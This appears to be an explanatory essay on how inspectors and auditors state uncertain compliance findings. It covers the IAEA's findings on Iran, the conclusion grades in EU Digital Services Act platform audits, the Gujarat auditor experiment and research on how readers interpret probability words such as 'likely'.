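Non-compliance is a legal judgement, and the Board makes it by voting. Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the UN Security Council. According to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion piece, the Board put this off three times before voting 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, on 9 September 2026. Iran had still not engaged on the old questions, so the case on the uranium traces was much the same as fifteen months earlier, and the delay reflected diplomacy more than evidence. Russia and China voted against and can veto any action in the Security Council.

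### Iran after the attacks

Israel began bombing Iran the day after the resolution of June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement reached in Cairo in September 2025 set out how inspections would resume. By November, Grossi told the Board, inspectors had returned to almost all the undamaged sites in Tehran (IAEA, 2025), but not to the bombed ones. Iran ended the agreement that month, after the Board passed another resolution. New American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026, and since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant.

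The inspectors therefore drew a conclusion for 2025 about the undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. They saw no sign of diversion at the undamaged sites and concluded that the declared material there had stayed in peaceful use, according to Sada El-Balad's *مصير مجهول لليورانيوم*. A financial auditor who disclaims an opinion on a company's accounts may not also approve part of them, because readers might read too much into the approval. The IAEA accepted that risk in order to report what it did know. It was probably right to, but the unverified material matters more, because it includes about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. With further enrichment, this would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by an IAEA yardstick, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

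The 440.9 kg figure is an estimate for 13 June 2025, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The IAEA now says that it cannot give any information on the size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium. In a report on 13 November 2026, it wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) correctly describes this as a gap in international control, not evidence of diversion.

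The dispute over uranium traces is easy to confuse with the dispute over access to bombed sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the non-compliance finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal of access. The IAEA and Reuters date the finding to June 2025, before the bombing began. Reuters describes the June 2026 resolution as a demand that Iran declare its uranium and let inspectors verify it.

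### Iran's objections

Iran's foreign ministry denies any non-compliance and attributes what others call non-compliance to the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks can't explain the June 2025 finding, which came before them. The ministry's objection is much stronger against complaints about access since then. The IAEA judged Iran too dangerous for its inspectors and admits that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation". The United States also sponsored the referral after bombing the sites it wanted inspected.

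The other sponsors, Britain, France, Germany and the United States, cite Bushehr in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) as evidence that Iran can arrange inspections whenever it sees an advantage in them. Iran also owes the IAEA a written report on the uranium at the bombed sites, which it could provide without putting any inspector in danger. But the report would state where the uranium is, and Iran, which has been bombed twice, may fear that it would be used as a target list. Iran has cited its "essential security considerations".

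Part of the argument is legal, so no inspection could settle it. Iran says its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime, while the IAEA says nobody may suspend the agreement under any circumstances. Iran also insists that one of its reporting rules, modified Code 3.1, is voluntary, according to *Iran response to IAEA board report* (2025) from Soldier of the Pen, a blog critical of Tehran. The IAEA calls it a legal obligation. The rule requires a state to send design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, whereas the older rule let it wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive.

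Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is. Under the newer rule, it would presumably have known long before.

In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, but reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to resume its safeguards obligations when conditions allow, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

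### What a clean search is worth

The IAEA could truthfully have written that it had found no sign of diversion at the bombed enrichment plants since June 2025, even though its inspectors had not been inside them in that time.

Suppose that an inspector thinks, before looking, that there is a probability $p$ of a breach, and that the search would find a breach with probability $d$ if there was one. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a breach becomes

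$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

With an invented starting probability of 30%, the results are:

| Chance that the search would find a breach | Probability of a breach after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% (no access) | 30% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 95% | 2% |

"We found no evidence of a breach" is true in all three rows. A reader can tell the rows apart only if the inspector also states what it could examine, as the CTBTO did for its sensors.

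The formula assumes that a refusal of access is not itself evidence, which is often wrong. If a country with something to hide would refuse inspectors 90% of the time, and an innocent one 45% of the time, a refusal raises the 30% to 46%. If the country has just been bombed, an innocent government might refuse 80% of the time, and the same refusal raises the 30% only to 33%. The best case for Iran's objection is that the attacks made refusal much weaker evidence of diversion, though they did not make diversion less likely.

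An auditor of an AI developer faces the same limits. If the company chooses which models and logs to hand over, the auditor can at most reach a conclusion about the conduct the company declared. Only an auditor with the right to look where it chooses can say much about undeclared incidents. A proposal for "AI Assurance Levels" would grade audits partly on such access. In the invented Californian case, the auditor could truthfully write that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the engineer opened the alert on 3 March, but the company had deleted the log that would have shown it.

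## What happened when EU platform audits allowed only positive or negative conclusions?

Accountants can disclaim an opinion when they could not see enough, and nuclear inspectors can limit a conclusion to declared material. The firms that audit large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) have no such grade. Article 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) gives them three conclusions to choose from for each obligation:

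| Conclusion | What the auditor must have established with reasonable assurance |
|---|---|
| "Positive" | The platform complied |
| "Positive with comments" | The platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that do not affect the conclusion |
| "Negative" | The platform did not comply |

A benchmark here is a measure the platform uses to judge its own compliance, such as the number of hours it counts as "timely". The regulation defines reasonable assurance as a "high but not absolute" level and does not quantify it.

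"Positive with comments" is a pass rather than a middle grade. An auditor who suspects a breach but is not sure of it cannot use any of the three conclusions. In that case, paragraph 8 of the article requires only an explanation of why the auditor could not reach reasonable assurance.

Suppose, for illustration, that reasonable assurance means being 95% sure. An auditor who puts the chance of a breach at 3% writes "positive", and one who puts it at 97% writes "negative". Anyone between 5% and 95% writes an explanation instead. The Californian auditor in the invented case, at 24%, would be in the same group as one at 90% and one who had seen no evidence. The US State Department's "compliance concern" is also a broad grade, but readers at least learn from it that the government has some reason for suspicion. A platform auditor may mention a suspicion in the explanation, but the regulation doesn't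 require it.

### One failure decides the overall opinion

The overall opinion on the platform's compliance with its legal obligations is "negative" if any conclusion is negative, "positive with comments" if none is negative but at least one has comments, and "positive" only if every conclusion is positive.

A clean result is very hard to get because a platform must meet every obligation. One with 80 obligations and an independent 99% chance of meeting each has a $0.99^{80} \approx 45\%$ chance of meeting them all. At 94%, roughly the average in the second year of audits, the chance is under 1%.

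Under the rule, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. This stops a platform from hiding one serious breach behind seventy trivial successes, and it spares the auditor from deciding how many missing statistics equal one failure to protect children. But the overall opinion then contains almost no information about severity. A platform that left a figure out of a transparency report gets the same grade as one that failed every obligation. Because only the first negative conclusion changes the overall opinion, an auditor who wants to spare a client has most reason to be lenient when only one obligation is in doubt.

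The three definitions of an overall opinion don't properly account for refusals to conclude. A report with 79 positive conclusions and one refusal meets none of them. A report with 79 refusals and one "positive with comments" literally meets the definition of "positive with comments", although the auditor may also decline to give an overall opinion.

### The results in 2024 and 2025

The first audit reports came out in late 2024 and covered 19 platforms and search engines. The tallies that cover both years come from KPMG, one of the auditors. KPMG staff wrote in *Compact* that every first-cycle report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) lists no "not compliant" results for eleven of the 19, so its count of the same reports seems to conflict with KPMG's.

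The two counts probably agree once the categories are matched. Zornetta has a column for "partly compliant", which isn't one of the regulation's grades. That column is empty for X, although X's auditor gave "positive with comments" 27 times, so Zornetta must have counted that grade as compliance. For Facebook, the column includes a transparency report that left out required information, which sounds like a negative conclusion. If "partly compliant" and "not compliant" both count as negative, they make up 11% of the conclusions reached, the same as KPMG's figure. Every platform except Wikipedia then has at least one negative conclusion, as KPMG's staff wrote.

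The table below uses Zornetta's counts on that reading, except for X, where the figures come from the audit report. Zornetta's compliance count for X is one higher.

| Platform | Auditor | Complied, with or without comments | Fell short | No conclusion, because the Commission was investigating | No conclusion, for lack of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | EY | 77 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
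| Facebook | EY | 47 | 5 | 14 | 0 |
| Google Maps | EY | 70 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Google Play | EY | 58 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Google Search | EY | 32 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google Shopping | EY | 62 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Instagram | EY | 50 | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| Pinterest | EY | 61 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Snapchat | EY | 64 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| YouTube | EY | 62 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| AliExpress | KPMG | 40 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Amazon Store | KPMG | 69 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
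| TikTok | KPMG | 53 | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Bing | Deloitte | 26 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Booking.com | Deloitte | 33 | 17 | 0 | 30 |
| LinkedIn | Deloitte | 46 | 19 | 0 | 4 |
| Zalando | Deloitte | 64 | 5 | 0 | 18 |
| X | FTI Consulting | 71 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Wikipedia | Holistic AI | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Auditors declined to conclude in about one case in twelve. They cited missing evidence in 57 cases, 55 of them in Deloitte's four reports. Deloitte's clients may have kept unusually poor records, and Deloitte did find that LinkedIn had no documented inventory of the systems behind its transparency report. But EY audited ten services and apparently never lacked evidence except where the Commission was investigating. That is a little hard to believe, and it suggests that the firms used different standards for deciding between a pass, a failure and insufficient evidence.

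The second cycle, published in late 2025, covered 23 services. KPMG reports these overall opinions (the names in the "negative" row follow by elimination from the list in Compact):

| Overall opinion, 2025 | Services |
|---|---|
| Positive | Stripchat |
| Positive with comments | Snapchat |
| Negative | AliExpress, Amazon, Apple App Store, Bing, Booking.com, Google Maps, Google Play, Google Search, Google Shopping, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Pornhub, Shein, TikTok, Wikipedia, X, Xvideos, YouTube, Zalando |
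| None | Facebook, Instagram |

Two more services, Temu and XNXX, had not published a report by December 2025.

The audits look good at the level of single obligations. Positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, conclusions with comments fell from 17% to 15%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. But someone who read only the overall opinions would think that the platforms were doing terribly and that Wikipedia had gone from the best result to the worst in a year.

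KPMG calls this "clear overall progress". Some of it may be progress, but each year's percentages add up to 100, so they leave out the cases where auditors declined to reach a conclusion. If an auditor finds a breach one year and declines to conclude the next, the negative share falls even if the platform has changed nothing. Findings at X changed in this way on obligations that the Commission was investigating. The two years also cover different groups of services, because four were new in 2025.

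The third audit cycle covers 2025–2026. On the earlier timetable, its reports were due in late November or early December 2026. Compact expected a wider scope, with new rules on researchers' access to data and new guidelines on protecting minors. None of the 23 services in the second cycle was an AI chatbot.

### Refusing to conclude during an investigation

EY gave no conclusion on 14 DSA provisions for Facebook, including those on deceptive design, the protection of minors and the assessment of systemic risks. KPMG gave none on six provisions for TikTok. EY said it could not form an opinion because open Commission investigations might "present potentially significant contrary evidence" that it had not seen (quoted in Holznagel, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*).

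Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reports that the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, KPMG and Deloitte belong, advised auditors in many cases not to conclude on an obligation the Commission was already investigating. Albert suspects the underlying worry was liability, since an auditor who had written "positive" might face legal or professional trouble if the Commission later found a breach.

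Holznagel replies that nothing in the DSA lets an auditor skip a provision because a regulator is investigating it. The platforms had not obstructed the work either, since EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. Sensitive material would justify redacting the published report, but not leaving out the audit. An independent check is presumably most useful for an obligation under investigation.

EY's argument is partly right. An open investigation is a sign that something may be wrong, and an auditor who cannot see the file may be unable to reach reasonable assurance in either direction. If the scale has no grade for a suspected breach, the auditor can then only decline to give a conclusion. But the same argument would justify declining in any audit, because someone else may always hold contrary evidence. The regulation also tells auditors who have reasonable doubts to adapt their methods until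 they have the evidence they need. It lists "external indications" of risk among the sources of such doubts and requires tests where they arise, whereas EY treated the doubt as a reason to stop.

A grade for suspected breaches would have removed much of the liability problem. If EY had tested the provisions and reported a concern with its reasons, a later Commission decision could hardly have shown the concern to be wrong, even if it found no breach.

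### Using the platform's own benchmarks

Many obligations in the DSA use words such as "timely" and "frequently" without defining them, so someone has to decide what they mean before auditing compliance. EY mostly copied the text of each provision into its report as the audit criterion and added the platform's own definition where one existed. Under its agreement with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

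Facebook, for instance, defines "timely" handling of a complaint as handling it within 72 hours. It considers a user to be "frequently" posting manifestly illegal content once they reach seven infringements in a year, and then blocks their content in the country concerned for 24 hours. Holznagel finds the second benchmark surprisingly friendly to infringers. EY's conclusions show whether Facebook met its own definitions, which isn't quite the same as whether it obeyed the law.

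The regulation is partly to blame. It requires auditors to define their criteria "on the basis of" information from the platform, including the platform's benchmarks. Holznagel thinks this can only mean using compatible measurements, since the DSA itself requires auditors to assess compliance with the Act. According to Zornetta, accounting firms argued during the consultation on the regulation that leaving the criteria to each auditor would make results harder to compare and could undermine independence. Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation, whom Zornetta quotes, had the opposite concern, that platforms could supply the "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework".

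The scale can hide doubt about whether the platform has read the law correctly, because an auditor who has remarks on a benchmark may record them under "positive with comments", which is still a passing grade. If the benchmark is far too lax, the right conclusion is "negative", but only an auditor willing to interpret the law can reach it.

Auditors can miss problems this way, as they did with Facebook's option to turn off personalised recommendations. The DSA requires large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Campaign groups objected that Facebook's setting does not last, so users have to choose it again. EY did not mention the problem, and Holznagel says this is because EY never asked what an effective choice would require.

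The new guidelines on minors may help a little, because platforms could use them as benchmarks and auditors could ask platforms to justify departures from them. They state, for example, that a user's own declaration of age is no longer enough. But they are not binding, so an auditor could still accept the platform's version.

### No assurance on algorithms

In its report on YouTube, EY warned that algorithms may not always operate as intended and may reproduce the biases of the people who programmed them. EY therefore gave no "opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on how YouTube designs, runs and monitors its algorithmic systems. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements.

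An auditor can reasonably decline to vouch for every output of a system that ranks millions of videos, but several obligations are largely about algorithms, including the duty to assess how recommender systems contribute to systemic risks such as harm to elections or to children. An auditor who excludes the design and operation of those systems can check little more than paperwork. For YouTube, EY compared the recommender's code and documentation with the published description of its main parameters, and inspected the scoring criteria in the company's risk assessment. EY gave no sign of having questioned those criteria or looked for risks that YouTube had missed.

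Holznagel argues that if algorithms may not work as intended, the auditor should test them. The regulation requires such tests only when the auditor has reasonable doubts, so an auditor who declares no doubts can avoid them. By 2024, researchers, journalists and whistleblowers had given plenty of reasons for doubt about recommender systems.

Auditors also said that the required standard was too high. Zornetta notes that there are few precedents for reasonable assurance in complex, non-financial systems. One contributor to the consultation proposed limited assurance instead. That would have led to fewer refusals, but the conclusions would have provided less assurance, and auditors would still have had no way to grade a suspected breach.

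### FTI Consulting's audit of X

The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023. Unlike the accounting firms, X's auditor, the consultancy FTI Consulting, reached conclusions on the provisions under investigation. Its report, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*, covers the year to 23 August 2024. It has 44 positive conclusions, 27 positive with comments, nine negative and two refusals to conclude, so the overall opinion was negative.

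FTI was the only first-cycle auditor to fail a platform on its risk assessment and mitigation. It found, among other things, that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems influence each risk. X also leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. It had listed this policy only as a safeguard, and FTI recommended also assessing it as a source of risk.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, in its first non-compliance decision under the Act. FTI had given a conclusion on all three provisions:

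| Breach found by the Commission | FTI's conclusion in 2024 | FTI's basis |
|---|---|---|
| Paid blue checkmark deceives users | Negative | X lacked a proper process for spotting deceptive design |
| Advertising repository is not transparent or reliable enough | Positive with comments | A public repository existed, though FTI's test of one access route failed |
| Researchers lack access to public data | Positive | Mainly X's written statement and interviews, plus some applications for access |

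By the grades alone, FTI caught one breach in three. Its reasons show something different in each case.

According to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025), the Commission objected to the checkmark because anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully verifying them. FTI's entry on deceptive design does not mention the checkmark. FTI tried out the site, including its subscription options, and wrote that the interface showed no obviously deceptive design. It still gave a negative conclusion, because X had no structured way to prevent such design. FTI's conclusion matched the Commission's for a different reason. FTI had found a weak internal control and reported it as a breach because the scale had no grade between positive and negative.

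The DSA requires the advertising repository to be searchable both on a website and through an API, which lets other software query the data directly. FTI's test of the API ended in an error message. FTI wrote that it "could not reach a reasonable level of assurance" on this element, and then found X compliant "overall". The regulation sets the level of assurance for the whole obligation, so FTI should have explained the gap and withheld its conclusion. Instead, it wrote "Not Applicable" in the section for elements it could not audit. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission found the repository "insufficiently transparent and unreliably accessible". FTI had much of the evidence for this, but a reader who looked only at the grade would not have known.

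The conclusion on researchers' access to data is the weakest. X promised in writing to answer requests from the authorities, and FTI was satisfied because the authorities had not yet made any. But this provision gives researchers access to public data without a request from an authority. FTI appears to have reused its reasoning from a neighbouring provision, where the same sentences make more sense. It did look at some researchers' applications and saw no unreasonable refusals. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission found researchers could no longer get the data independently and that X's procedures were full of obstacles. The Commission had already accused X of this in preliminary findings, which an auditor should have treated as a reason to test harder.

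The comparison is limited because the Commission had longer to investigate and more power to demand evidence than FTI. Its decision also provides little evidence about FTI's other 79 conclusions and refusals, and the investigation into X's handling of systemic risks was still open when the Commission fined the company.

FTI also used "positive with comments" for conduct that it described as a breach. X's first risk assessment was due four months after its designation on 25 April 2023, but X finished it in September. FTI called X "non-compliant" yet graded the obligation "positive with comments", noting that X had told the authorities about the delay. X must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. The system that orders replies to posts had no such version until 9 August 2024, two weeks before the end of the audited year, and FTI did not have time to test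 the new version. FTI graded that obligation "positive with comments" too.

The regulation requires auditors to document a breach that lasted for only part of the period, but does not specify which grade to give it. "Positive with comments" therefore covered a late document, a failed test, an untested repair and some confusing menus. One duty appears twice in FTI's table, once as negative and once as positive, presumably through a copying error. FTI states in its summary that X does not keep the documents behind a risk assessment, as it is required to, but gives no conclusion on that duty in the table.

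Still, outsiders can find all these faults because FTI explained its reasoning. EY's 14 refusals on Facebook cannot turn out to be wrong, but they give a reader nothing to check. However, FTI loosened the standard by describing reasonable assurance as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee but considered adequate", which is weaker than the regulation's "high but not absolute".

### Who chooses the auditor

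X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's open investigation and the possibility that the Commission might interpret the law differently. For the second cycle, X replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, and BDO gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating. AliExpress was the only other first-cycle platform to change auditors.

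Changing auditors is legal, and some EU rules for other audits require it, to stop auditors from growing too close to their clients. X's motive can only be inferred. Albert thinks X chose a firm it could expect to withhold its opinions, and the order of events fits that. Other auditors will have noticed that the one firm to fail a platform on systemic risk lost the client a year later.

The DSA has some safeguards for auditor independence. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, may not accept a fee that depends on the result, and may not serve the same platform for more than ten years. But the platform still picks the auditor, pays it and can drop it.

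*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to commission a yearly pollution audit. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the readings to the state regulator. The researchers randomly moved about half of the plants to a new system for two years, in which auditors were randomly assigned to plants and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants soon after the audits. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

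Under the old system, the reported readings bunched just below the legal limit. For particulates, the fine dust from a chimney, the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, whereas independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

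The bunching suggests that many auditors were writing down whatever number would pass, rather than measuring badly. A pass mark gives a dishonest auditor a target, and a reading just under it looks more plausible than a perfect one.

The Gujarat findings may not fully apply to EU platform audits, where nobody has shown that auditors invent results. The problems there are milder and consist of refusals, borrowed benchmarks and generous passing grades. The researchers in Gujarat also changed most of the incentives at once, so their experiment cannot fully separate the effect of random assignment from that of central payment or repeat checks. Platform audits are also harder to check, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether a risk assessment was diligent, whereas an engineer can repeat a chimney measurement.

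Random assignment would also be difficult for platforms, because three firms did 17 of the first 19 audits and many large accounting firms already work for the companies they would audit. Repeat checks look easier to copy. The Commission could retest a few randomly chosen conclusions from each report and publish how often the auditor had been right. In its decision on X, it incidentally retested three of FTI's conclusions. But the Commission investigates where it already suspects a breach, so its decisions cannot show how many of the other positive conclusions, at X or elsewhere, would be confirmed by a retest.

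## Do readers understand words such as "likely" and "probable"?

Platform auditors could use a grade between "positive" and "negative", but only if readers understood the word chosen for it. American intelligence officers found out in 1951 that readers can badly misunderstand such wording. That March, they sent policymakers an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites "should be considered a serious possibility".

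Sherman Kent sat on the board that had approved the estimate. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalls that a few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

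The disagreement among the board members was worse than their disagreement with the reader. A reader who misunderstands a phrase can ask what it means, as this one did, but authors who mean different odds by the same phrase have no shared finding to explain. In the same way, three partners at an audit firm could sign off on "probable breach" with different odds in mind, each sure that the other two agreed.

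Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that gave a range of odds for each phrase. They began with eleven phrases, decided that their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions, and cut the list to five. They reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, much as an accountant issues a disclaimer when there isn't enough evidence to form an opinion. They also banned phrases such as "serious possibility".

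Kent also noticed that analysts liked to write "we believe it is likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, together they mean about 56%, which is lower than the author intends. He ruled that only "likely" should express the odds. The State Department doesn't define "assesses that", so it is also unclear whether that phrase expresses odds of its own.

### Likelihood and confidence

The chart never became official, but US intelligence analysts now have a binding version in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It sets seven bands of likelihood and treats "likely" and "probable" as synonyms. The Reagan administration used both words in 1984 without saying whether they differed.

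ODNI also separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for that judgement is. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. If an auditor writes, "We have low confidence that the company very likely reported late," a reader may conclude that the company probably reported on time. It is clearer to write that the company very likely reported late, and then, in a new sentence, that confidence is low because the judgement rests on one engineer's memory.

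The directive grew out of intelligence failures. According to the US government's National Intelligence University, the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress in 2004 to require agencies to check whether their reports express uncertainty properly. The first version of the directive followed in 2007.

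The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, also has two scales, one for confidence and one for likelihood. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) tell report authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Report authors use these ratings to set a confidence level from "very low" to "very high", which readers should not interpret as a probability. The likelihood scale has percentages, and report authors generally use it only when confidence is high.

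| Phrase, or nearest equivalent | Kent | ODNI | Mastrandrea and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | No separate band | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely, probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | No separate band | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–1% |

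American intelligence analysts call a 60% chance "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". The climate panel's bands overlap, so anything "virtually certain" is also "likely". The Californian auditor's 24% chance of a breach is "unlikely" on all three scales.

If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the climate panel's writers report this and give no level of confidence. They may not use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. The same rule would stop an auditor from writing "50%" merely because the logs were gone. Followed strictly, though, it would also keep probabilities out of findings where the possible harm is grave and the evidence thin, and a regulator might want them most in those findings. Mastrandrea and colleagues partly allow for this by encouraging writers to report unlikely outcomes with severe consequences.

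They also suggest that each author write down an estimate before the group discusses it, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. Separate estimates would have quickly exposed the Yugoslav problem. But the system is hard to use. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes criticism that authors applied the scales inconsistently in the panel's fifth assessment and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear.

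### Experiments with readers

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether the public understood the IPCC's terms for probability. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community and showed them 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, a few of them reworded. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability its authors had in mind. One group saw only the words, another could call up the panel's table of meanings at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each term.

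The table helped little. "Very likely" was supposed to mean more than 90%, but only 3% of the volunteers who saw just the words, and 6% of those with the table, gave a range entirely above 90%. For "likely" the figures were 8% and 16%. About half of both groups gave a range for "very unlikely" that was entirely outside the intended one. Most volunteers also put some of the terms in the wrong order.

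This is a strict test, because someone who took "very likely" to mean 85–95% counted as only partly consistent, as did most answers. Some of the reworded sentences were also confusing, such as one in which it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would "not continue to become more frequent". But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the double negatives can't explain much of the result.

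Readers understand these words better when the numbers are printed in the same sentence than when they are in a linked table. In a later study of about 10,000 people in 24 countries, 27% of interpretations matched the panel's meaning when readers had a link to its table, which they opened only about one time in eight. With the numbers in the sentence, 40% matched, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

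In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the American intelligence scale. They had 924 members of the public, mostly Australian, read eight statements from US intelligence reports. The researchers measured how much each reader's probability range overlapped with the official one. If the official range is 5–20% and a reader answers 1–15%, the two share 10 points out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

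| How readers saw the scale | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up when the mouse is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range printed in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the readers who had the link clicked it. Those who did still reached only 44%, so neglect of the table does not fully explain the problem. Even when shown the range, readers gave a best estimate outside it 18% of the time. They may have been careless, or thought that the analysts meant something other than what they wrote.

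The overlap measure penalises readers who interpret a word more narrowly than the official range. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% is entirely within the official 55–80% but scores only 60%. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, David Mandel and Daniel Irwin therefore reanalysed the data with a more forgiving measure, and brackets still performed better.

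Another option is to choose numbers that match how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales this way and found that readers understood them better than the official American, British and IPCC scales. But people tend to read extreme phrases as less extreme than intended, so a scale based on their usage may have no phrase for a 1% chance, which is a serious gap for auditors assessing the risk of rare disasters.

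Professionals don't agree on what these words mean much better than the public does. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025) reports a Scottish study in which avalanche forecasters and the people who use their forecasts put numbers on the same terms. The two groups' average answers matched well, but individual answers did not. Of 19 professional forecasters, ten took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and the lowest answer was that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche.

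### The same word in two sets of accounts

Accountants use these words to decide what a company must record. Under US rules, a company facing a lawsuit records the loss if it is "probable" and the company can estimate it. If the loss is only "reasonably possible", the company describes it in a note, and if it is "remote", the company can usually leave it out. The rules define these terms without numbers. A probable event is "likely to occur", the chance of a remote one is "slight", and "reasonably possible" covers everything in between.

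International accounting rules use "probable" to mean more likely than not, so a company with a 60% chance of losing a case has a probable loss. Under American rules, accountants generally expect "probable" to mean odds well above even, so the same company may only have to disclose the case in a note instead of deducting the loss from its profits. Two auditors who agree about the lawsuit could therefore approve profits that differ by its full cost.

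### How wording distorts a compliance finding

Readers interpret extreme phrases too moderately. In the study by Wintle and colleagues, people took "almost certainly" to mean a lower probability than the official range and "almost no chance" to mean a higher one. An auditor who writes that a company "almost certainly" broke a rule will therefore sound less sure than intended, and one who writes that there is "almost no chance" of a breach will leave more suspicion than the evidence warrants. People interpreted milder terms too strongly, with an average estimate for "likely" of 73–75%, compared with the official midpoint of 67.5%. Readers may therefore see less difference between "likely" and "almost certainly" than the auditor intended.

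Negative wording also changes the impression a probability gives. Kent admitted that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, and that calling it "improbable" will probably sound far more dismissive than the author intends. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A control group had given both phrases the same odds.

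The Californian auditor could express a 24% chance of late reporting as "It is unlikely that the company reported late" or "there is about a one in four chance that the company reported late". A busy official might close the file after reading the first and request the server records after reading the second. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend giving both probabilities, which here would mean a 24% chance that the company broke the law and a 76% chance that it did not.

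Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, whereas numbers do the opposite. An auditor who must inform a regulator without deciding for it therefore has good reason to prefer numbers.

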